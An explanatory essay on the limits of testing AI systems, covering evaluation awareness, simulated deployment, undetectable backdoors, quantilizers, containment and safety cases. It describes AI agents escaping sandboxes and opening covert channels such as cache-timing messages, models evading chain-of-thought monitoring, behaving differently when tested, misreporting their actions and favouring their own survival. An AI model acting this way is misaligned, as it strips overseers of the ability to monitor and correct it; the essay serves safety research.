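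The Hugging Face attack shows that developers can't assume communication between agents is limited just because they meant it to be, since the agents set up their message board from inside separate sandboxes. The attack was not a test of Drexler's design, because almost all the agents involved ran on the same model, they had similar goals, and OpenAI had not given any of them a reason to report the others.

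Ordinary debate also fits Drexler's conditions poorly, since it has only two debaters, who may be copies of the same model and who exchange messages over several rounds. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. Adding more agents does not necessarily provide more checks. Anthropic has found that teams of agents working towards a common goal produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

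Diversity seems the most useful of Drexler's conditions, because it helps against both deliberate collusion and shared blind spots. But it is hard to achieve if every capable model learns from much the same data, since models from different companies may then make the same mistakes even if their goals differ.

### Should developers rely on AI help at all?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks using one powerful AI to control another is a bad plan. In *Godzilla Strategies*, he compares it to asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. He argues that something unexpected always goes wrong and that these plans leave no way to recover, so his objection doesn't depend on a particular failure. Developers use an AI overseer because they can't see the problems themselves, so if the overseer fails, they won't notice.

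Many readers replied that engineers routinely build reliable systems out of unreliable parts. For instance, computers store extra information that lets them detect and repair damaged data. Wentworth answered that this works because engineers have a well-tested theory of how data gets damaged, and that no comparable theory exists for AI. He thinks that if developers understood models that well, the understanding would provide most of the safety and the second AI would add little.

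Another reader pointed out that people often do better when parties more powerful than they are compete for their approval, as customers do when companies compete. On this view, developers face two dangerous systems either way and are choosing whether the two are alike or rivals. If they are rivals, developers can favour whichever is more helpful. The argument is reasonable while people can still choose between the systems and judge which one helped, but weaker once they can't.

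The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues the opposite in *AI for AI safety*. Companies will use AI to speed up the development of more capable AI, so if safety research has to rely on human labour, it will probably fall behind unless companies slow down a great deal. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up now on AI, which he calls both the most powerful and the most dangerous tool available.

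Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety greatly but not yet able to take power from humanity, given the precautions in place. Developers could try to prolong this period as much as possible and use the systems for safety work. He isn't sure that the period will exist, or that it will last long enough to be useful.

He takes three objections especially seriously. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe. Systems that want power may deliberately do worse on safety research than on other work. Any system capable enough to help may already be capable enough to take over.

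Wentworth and Carlsmith disagree partly because they judge AI oversight by different standards. Wentworth asks whether it would be reliable enough to depend on, while Carlsmith asks whether developers would be better off without it. It probably isn't reliable enough yet, but developers of current systems probably wouldn't be better off without it. For example, AI monitors caught OpenAI's September escape during the run, and the failure could still have been recoverable if they had missed it. The case for relying on AI help weakens as failures become harder to notice and undo.

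Developers can test how much AI help improves human judgement before they have to depend on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts a task that experts can already judge, and checking whether AI help brings their verdicts closer to the experts'. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with its own AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could repeat this with stronger and stronger agents hiding the errors, and measure how quickly the share found falls.

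## Which failures can testing not find?

Testing can't find a failure that depends on something the test leaves out, such as the AI system's belief that the situation is real, the scale of ordinary use, or an input that nobody yet knows how to produce. For example, the complaints firm's system might hide the complaint form on the live website but never on a practice one. In the toy model of two searches, dᵢ for such a flaw stays close to zero however many tests the developers run.

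### How well do models recognise a test?

Newer models are better at recognizing that they are being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort records of conversations and coding sessions into tests and real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

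Those models were answering a direct question. Whether a model thinks of the possibility unprompted matters more, and developers usually check this by reading its chain of thought. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of the time Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite evidence that OpenAI's o3 began *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone will check or grade its work, during training that targeted only its capabilities.

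A model can also notice a test without writing anything down. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. This makes it hard to interpret low rates of models mentioning tests. Beam's developer reports in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that, except in jailbreak tests, the model mentioned being in a test about as often during safety tests as in real use. This is reassuring if Beam writes down what it notices, but weak evidence otherwise. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

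*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model talked so often about being tested that the results were unreliable.

Telling a model that it is talking to real users doesn't stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised their estimates further, whatever the models had been told.

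### Do models behave better in tests?

Six OpenAI models all did worse in a test of whether they respect warnings than in similar situations in real coding sessions, although one would expect a model that recognizes a test to behave better in it. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen made the comparison in a study that OpenAI discussed in its December account of how it measures alignment. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

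The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection. This makes sense because a warning in the middle of a task looks a lot like an instruction planted by an attacker, and a model would do well on an injection test by ignoring it. However, the study matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and the cases in which models guessed wrong may have been harder.

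OpenAI has stronger evidence of cause and effect from an experiment that changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty, and others swapped these goals. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without that tool. OpenAI found that the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

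Developers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every good result is a little too good, since a model may also do worse in a test than in real use. According to OpenAI, models that scored higher on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help a developer choose between two models. But a developer couldn't use it to tell how often either one would ignore a warning.

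There is also evidence that awareness of being tested often makes little difference. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's statements about being in a test had a limited effect on its behavior. It also cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%. Recognizing a test without saying so could still matter, but these results count against assuming that every model behaves very differently when it recognizes a test.

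### Simulating a deployment

Tests are often recognisable because someone made them up, so one way round the problem is to start from real situations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, chooses a user message at random and deletes everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next reply.

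An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model with fixed instructions counts the known kinds to produce a forecast. After the release, the same grader grades real conversations with the new model, which shows how accurate the forecast was. Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations.

They also measured how test-like the simulations seemed to GPT-5.2.

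| Sign of evaluation awareness | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model, reading the record, called it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model wrote that it was in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasoned about how someone would check its work | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In the simulations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. Many of the real conversations that the model misclassified as tests involved users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork, so those errors are understandable.

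When the true rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories that allow a comparison, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble before. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the true ones.

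Overall, however, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that the next model will misbehave exactly as often as the last. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories, and the simulation was closer in 8 of those. Developers most need a forecast when rates change this much.

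The largest error involved *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the simulated and real software, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the software their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found, in retrospect, that their audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. This is an example of finding a failure nobody had listed, but the failure was fairly common and they already knew it was there.

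Coding agents are harder to simulate because they use tools that read and change things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could cause the harm that developers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, and gave it information such as a copy of the original code and records of past tool calls. A judge shown a real continuation and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without that information. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

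Even an ordinary chat retains one sign that it is simulated, because an older model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that conversations looked more or less test-like depending on which company's model wrote them, even after another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. This should matter less to OpenAI, which uses its own models' conversations, than to an outsider who has to use someone else's. Williams and colleagues' estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with a public collection of old ChatGPT conversations, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

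### What appears only at scale or over time?

A simulation may contain no examples of a very rare failure, even a serious one. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the bias. This could make rare failures much easier to find, but developers need to know roughly where to look. It wouldn't help with a failure that comes from a new ability if nothing in the old conversations would lead the model to use it.

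Other failures build up over a long task. OpenAI's simulation usually generates only the next reply, so it could miss a harmful tool call that comes after hundreds of harmless-looking ones. OpenAI noted in July that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. After its long-running model failed in ways that tests had missed, the company began monitoring entire runs.

Failures that involve several agents can be very unlikely to appear in a small test. Suppose one agent in 10,000 leaves notes for others in a shared folder, and one in 10,000 acts on any note it finds. With 100 agents, the chance of having at least one of each is about 0.01%. With 30,000 agents, it is about 90%. Using 300 times as many agents makes the failure roughly 9,000 times as likely, so a developer who assumed that risk grows in proportion to the number of agents would badly underestimate it.

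Developers can test with thousands of agents, but the Hugging Face attack showed that a test that large has some of the same dangers as real use.

The conditions of use also change after release, so even an accurate forecast can go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI caused some of the variation during use by repeatedly adjusting the models' instructions.

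### What if nobody can produce the input?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, came up with an example of a failure that no amount of sampling would find. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that someone made by multiplying two large prime numbers. Nobody has published the primes, and nobody can work them out with current methods and computers. But anyone who had them could check them at once by multiplying.

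A hypothetical model behaves perfectly until it reads the two primes, then tries to seize power. Testers don't know the primes, and the chance of guessing one is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Adversarial training would therefore never penalise the behaviour, and longer tests or more computers for the attacker would make no practical difference. By contrast, the hidden triggers in *Sleeper Agents* were ordinary text that a lucky tester could have typed.

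The system couldn't find the primes either. In the toy model, a flaw that neither the developers nor the system can find is harmless, but that assumes the system has to find it by searching. Here, the system might eventually encounter the trigger without searching, if computers become powerful enough to factorise the number and someone publishes the primes.

RSA-2048 stands for any evidence that a model can easily check and developers can't fake, since few people would expect a model to respond to that number in particular. A model disposed to misbehave only outside tests could use such evidence to recognize when it wasn't being tested. If it assigned even a 15% probability to being in a test, it might behave well through years of ordinary use, and its test results would accurately reflect its behavior until it became certain that it wasn't in a test.

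### Backdoors that no test can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that testing can't detect. The holder of a secret key can slightly alter an input to get a different answer. Without the key, finding an input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers would take an unrealistic amount of computing time.

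The proof uses digital signatures, which let people confirm who sent a message. Signing requires a secret key, while checking a signature requires only a public one. The trainer builds the public key into the model, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it answers normally.

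The theorem assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key in a feasible amount of time. Cryptographers have not proved this, but they widely believe it, and much of the internet's security depends on it. If a forger had to guess 128 random bits, for example, trying every possibility at a billion guesses a second would take about 10²² years.

This version of the theorem covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who could examine the model might notice that it contained a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the model's weights and training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and method, and tampers only with the random numbers. But the result covers only certain methods that learn from randomly generated features, and these methods are much simpler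 than the ones companies use to train large language models.

In both cases, somebody has to plant the backdoor. The theorems are therefore a serious warning to a company that buys its model from a supplier it doesn't trust, but they don't show that a model would develop such a backdoor on its own.

### Would ordinary training produce such a failure?

Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce the factorisation example. A check for two unknown primes would never affect a model's score, because the primes would never appear, so the model would have to acquire the check by accident and keep it without any benefit. This is a good answer to the literal example, and to undetectable backdoors that arise without anyone planting them.

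It is less convincing about a general tendency to behave differently when the stakes look real. Models can already tell many tests from real use, and they learned to do so without anyone planting the ability. OpenAI's experiments also show that what a model believes about its grader can change how honest it is. A model with that tendency would only need to recognise good evidence that the stakes were real, so it wouldn't need a special circuit for RSA-2048.

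### Can developers look inside the model instead?

If behaviour in tests is misleading, developers can examine the model's internal activity. This has worked to some extent on large models, at least for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that simple probes could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models it studied, scoring above 0.7 where guessing would score 0.5. Li and colleagues cite similar results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which suggests that developers can sometimes detect this awareness even when the model doesn't write it down.

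Researchers can also *steer* a model by adding or removing a pattern in its internal activity while it runs. Li and colleagues cite several teams, including one at Anthropic, that changed how models behaved in safety tests by steering patterns linked to evaluation awareness. If developers can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, they can see how it behaves without that suspicion.

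The results aren't always so clear. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a 49-billion-parameter model showed a bias towards its own survival in 56.7% of cases. Suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated hardly changed that rate, while increasing that awareness lowered the rate to 39.9%. So awareness could make the model look better, but it doesn't seem to have affected the original result much. The model had mentioned being in a test in only 0.8% of its original answers.

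Neither technique would find a trigger like the two primes, because a probe can only measure activity that occurs. Christiano proposed letting the attacker describe the dangerous input instead of producing it, for example as "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer would then work out what the model would do with such a text. This avoids the impossible calculation, but the overseer would have to understand the model's internal workings far better than researchers understand those of any large model today.

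### Can developers remove a backdoor they cannot find?

In 2024, Goldwasser and another group of colleagues showed how to remove certain backdoors without detecting them, if the correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but a backdoored model answers 100 when the input is 7. A user who doesn't trust the model can pick a random number, say 5, and ask about 12 (7 + 5) and 5 instead of 7. The model answers 36 and 15, and the user subtracts to get 21, the right answer for 7, without needing to know that 7 was the trigger.

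The method needs a rule that connects the answer to one question with the answers to other, random-looking questions. Nobody has such a rule for writing a program or giving medical advice. Developers could reword their questions to a language model, which might disrupt a trigger that depends on exact wording, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this would work.

Another option is to detect the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, models this as a game. An attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on a randomly chosen trigger and the same almost everywhere else. The defender sees the function and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. This is easier than testing in one important way, because the defender doesn't have to produce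 the trigger. In Christiano's example, the defender would see the two primes when the model received them.

Defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples if computing power is unlimited. With realistic limits, defence is strictly easier, so a defender can protect some functions it cannot learn. But if the class is rich enough for an attacker to scramble a function's workings beyond recognition, no efficient defence works for the whole class.

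Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so that last result rules out any guarantee covering every function they could compute. It leaves open whether developers could defend networks produced by ordinary training, without deliberate scrambling. Both this work and the 2024 method for removing backdoors are mathematical results, and neither is a working defence for a large language model.

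## Can developers avoid having to out-search the system?

Developers can make it much easier to out-search the system, but nobody yet knows how to avoid having to do so. In the toy model, red-teaming, audits and oversight all raise dᵢ, the developers' hits on a flaw. Developers can also try to lower aᵢ, the system's hits, which would help even with flaws that no test can find.

### A system that does not look for a way out

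Yudkowsky thinks that out-searching the system is the wrong aim. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that an advanced AI should be designed so that it and its operators never come into conflict. Under this rule, developers who worry about what an AI might do on the internet should first ask how to build one that wouldn't try anything harmful there even if it had a connection, whereas their first thought is usually to disconnect its computers. If the AI is searching for a way out and developers are relying on it not to find one, the design has already failed. Their plan works only if people have thought of every class of escape the AI might consider, and they could never be confident that they had.

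Arbital still recommends disconnecting the computers as a fallback. A nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts down, but nobody expects a meltdown. Similarly, an escape attempt should shock developers, even if it fails, and make them look for the assumption that was wrong. The blogger thezvi applied a similar standard to the hacking incidents of summer 2026, writing that an AI fails the test when it tries to hack what it should know is a real target, whether or not it succeeds.

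This standard has a practical advantage because attempts are easier to find than successes. If one escape attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a developer who investigates every attempt gets about 1,000 times as many warnings as one who waits for a successful escape.

Building such a system is much harder than describing it, because useful searches tend to contain harmful ones. An AI that looks for ways to fetch coffee will, if it is clever enough, notice that it can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off. Arbital describes how some obvious repairs fail. If developers make the AI want to have an off button, it wants nobody to press the button. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want that, it tries to stop people from wanting it. If they make it want to shut down after someone presses the button, it builds a second agent to fetch the coffee. An AI that never thought about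 the button would avoid these problems, but a system that is good at explaining the world will tend to discover the button, since it is part of that world. Arbital calls the whole matter a major open problem.

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task but worse at staying within the limits users set, and that it sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Greater persistence could explain both changes, though OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause.

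No current training method guarantees that a system will meet the principle. thezvi wrote after the Hugging Face attack that developers need to fix the training pipeline and don't know how. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Even if a company trained a system that never looked for harmful routes, it would need evidence that it had succeeded. OpenAI points out that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so developers have to rely on more limited tests. The principle therefore gives training a better target, but developers still have to search for failures.

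### Limiting how hard the system selects

If developers can't stop a system from searching, they may be able to make it search less hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces one such proposal, researcher Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. It addresses problems such as an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care if it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action and comes from a source that people trust. For the stock market, the distribution might describe what careful human traders would do. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of those at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of what the traders would do.

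Let P(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps become at most 1/q times as likely as before, and the others drop to zero, so Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(a) · c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If careful traders would cause a crash in one choice in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause a crash in at most one choice in 10,000. The bound holds even if nobody has defined a crash or thought of the action that leads to one, so it also applies to unforeseen states.

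A quantilizer does worst when all the harmful actions score in the top 1%, where loopholes usually are. The firm with the complaints had ten loopholes among 10,000 possible actions. If the base distribution gave every action the same probability, the top 1% would contain 100 actions, including all ten loopholes. The quantilizer would pick a loophole 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random choice and 100% for a maximiser. A base distribution copied from honest managers would do far better, because they almost never hide a complaint form.

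The firm could get a similar bound quite easily by having a model that imitates its best managers write 100 plans, then carrying out the one with the highest score. A particular plan is at most 100 times as likely to appear among the 100 as it is in a single try, so the risk can rise by at most a factor of 100.

The main drawback is lost performance, because the bound limits good surprises as much as bad ones. If a trader would think of a brilliant strategy once in a million tries, the quantilizer will choose it at most once in 10,000. Its typical result is about as good as a person's best in 100 attempts, which is useful but won't satisfy a company that wants its system to do things no person could do. A smaller q improves performance but weakens the protection. At q = 0.000001, a one-in-a-million risk in the base distribution could become a certainty.

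Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. A risk of one in 10,000 per choice adds up to a 63% chance of at least one crash over 10,000 independent choices, compared with 1% for the traders. The increase in risk can be even larger when harm takes several steps. Suppose a crash requires three unusual steps, each of which a trader takes once in 1,000 times, so that all three occur together once in a billion. Applying the method separately to each step, with q = 0.01, could raise the chance of each to one in ten and the chance of all three to one in 1,000, a millionfold increase. Choosing a complete plan at the start would limit the increase to a factor of 100, but the plan would have to specify in advance how the system should react to events.

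The bound also depends on how rarely the base distribution causes harm. A model trained to imitate careful traders might cause a crash once in 10,000 choices instead of once in a million, which would weaken the guarantee to one in 100. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, developers would need to see about three million choices without a crash, and they would have to recognise the harm if it happened. A model that has already been through heavy reinforcement learning makes a poor base, because that training may have made choices that exploit loopholes common. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model of that kind.

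### Confining the search

Containment blocks routes to harm whether or not anyone has found the flaws along them, though it doesn't change what the system looks for. Developers are left with a narrower search, for ways the system could get out.

Since October 2026, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models with saved copies of web pages instead of live internet access. Each model runs in a sandbox that restricts what it can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network barrier cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on other controls.

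Extra layers of protection, like extra AI reviewers, add little if they share a weakness. Three layers that each fail once in 100 attempts would let through one attempt in a million if they failed independently. But if one attempt in 1,000 uncovers a login credential that opens all three, about one attempt in 1,000 will get through, and a fourth layer that accepts the same credential won't lower that rate.

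OpenAI looks for such weaknesses by having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their virtual machines or contact agents they shouldn't be able to. After the July attack, it kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the restrictions.

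According to an OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. This is a weaker claim than that they found no route at all. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways out of virtual machines. They also found that they could send messages between isolated machines by changing data in a processor's cache, a small store of fast memory, and timing how long it took to load. Arbital had given the hypothetical example of an AI sending mobile phone signals through carefully timed memory accesses, and warned that the real surprise would be something nobody had written down. The cache channel is fairly similar to that example.

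These tests are in some tension with the non-adversarial principle, because OpenAI is running searches for ways to escape. But it has told these agents to look, and it uses what they find to repair its defences. The tests still need their own strong containment, since the Hugging Face attack also began with OpenAI asking agents to hack something.

TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing require outside connections. OpenAI also acknowledges that more powerful models may discover weaknesses its current ones have missed. Confinement also can't prevent harm that a system can do with the access it needs for its job. The firm with the complaints must eventually let its system change the website, and the system can then use the loophole.

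Stricter isolation would also be more burdensome. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argued that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams inside them, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the burden. OpenAI's saved copy of the web avoids some of that burden because researchers can stay where they are. Adler's doubts were partly about a company making such a change alone, but Anthropic had started restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy.

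### Proving that a system is safe

A proof could cover inputs and situations that no tester tries, including the two secret primes in Christiano's example. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, because tests alone can't supply one. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They draw a comparison with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

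Their approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and others can check that proof. When a full proof isn't feasible, the verifier may instead establish an upper limit on the probability of harm.

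The specification is hard to write. To prove that a system will never take an action likely to harm a person, developers need formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general, though proposals exist. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a range of specifications learned from data, so that an error in any one matters less.

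That helps only if the specifications don't all leave out the same thing. The firm's managers might ask for a proof that the complaint form is always within two clicks of the home page. Their system could keep the form within two clicks and still add 300 compulsory questions to it. The proof would be correct, but the specification would have the same sort of gap as the original objective.

The world model can have gaps too. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to be cautious where it can't be exact. Suppose a company proves that its software passes no messages between two sandboxes. If its world model leaves out how long memory takes to load, the proof doesn't rule out the channel that OpenAI's agents found. For the company's website, the world model would also have to predict how customers behave. Verification therefore looks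 most useful at first for narrow jobs where people can say fairly exactly what the software should do, such as checking the software that confines an AI model. Dalrymple and colleagues are more optimistic that their approach could plausibly produce useful guarantees while keeping AI systems competitive.

### Giving the developers more time

Developers can also slow the system's search while they continue their own. How much this helps depends on how many flaws there are and how hard they are to find. Suppose a delay lets developers search 50% longer before release. In the toy model's case of a hundred findable flaws, the expected number the system finds falls by a factor of about 150. If flaws range evenly from obvious to almost undetectable, the number falls by about a third. With a million obscure flaws, it falls only from 0.90 to 0.86.

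A pause that stops all work also stops the developers' search for failures. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could safely restart. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many projects stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, and that safety and alignment work moved first.

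The pause after the September escape worked in a similar way. For 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI's red-teaming agents searched for weaknesses in the training environments. This is close to the best case for pacing, because the developers kept searching while the training run was stopped.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September slowed deployment rather than training. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, seven weeks later.

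Extra time helps developers most when the system stays the same while they search, but capability kept rising during the delay. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. The delay gave OpenAI time to work on faults it knew about, but the model it eventually released was in some ways harder to test because it was better at recognizing when it was being evaluated.

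One argument against pacing is its cost. OpenAI said its security work after the attack brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that waits can also lose customers and investors to a competitor that doesn't. If the less careful company then builds the most capable system, the pause may have made things worse. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. ITPro reports that California is suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

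This objection is much stronger against long pauses than short ones. OpenAI lost 11 days of training and delayed a flagship release by seven weeks, yet InfoCity reports that the new model still beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. This suggests that a leading company can stay competitive after a short delay to fix a specific fault. It is weak evidence about a pause of a year or more, which might be necessary if developers found that their tests were missing serious failures.

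All these pauses also began after OpenAI noticed a problem. Developers get no signal to stop from a flaw they haven't foreseen, so they would need a rule that makes them stop by default. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a similar rule. Before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, developers would have to document why they believe it is safe, ideally in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in other high-risk industries. OpenAI's safety cases now include red-teaming with large amounts of computing power.

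OpenAI says it can't yet make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. If every leading company followed the same rule, each would lose less by waiting. In September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called for slower development and stronger safety measures. But OpenAI's own staff and committees still decide when its evidence is good enough to continue.

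## How should the developers' search change estimates of catastrophe?

A search that finds no flaws should lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, but how much depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed. The search's chance of success is hard to judge because the estimate has to cover failures that nobody has thought of.

### Something not on the list

Suppose a forecaster lists the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe and adds up their probabilities. The total will be too low if the list is incomplete, so it needs a last entry for "something else". Philosophers of science call this the *catch-all hypothesis*, a term that Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, credits to Abner Shimony. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate it with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant. She assumes that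 each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive, which favours the careless kitchen by more than three million to one. But even a careless kitchen would produce this result only about once in 3,000 times, so she starts to suspect that her test strips are contaminated. If she had given contaminated strips a 1% chance beforehand and split the rest evenly between the two kinds of kitchen, contamination would now have a 98% chance.

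In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists in fundamental fields have repeatedly failed to think of plausible rivals to the theories they accepted. Today's scientists are probably missing some too, and should expect the right answer to be among them, so ruling out every rival they can think of doesn't show that the remaining theory is true. Stanford calls this the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes it as a combination of two older arguments: that the same data can fit several theories, and that many theories once held to be true turned out to be false. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, replies that the chance of a missing rival depends on how scientific communities work and how much time has passed.

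Developers who rule out every failure they can think of are in a similar position. Dellsén's reply applies to them too, because one small team working for a week is more likely to miss a flaw than many different teams working for several years.

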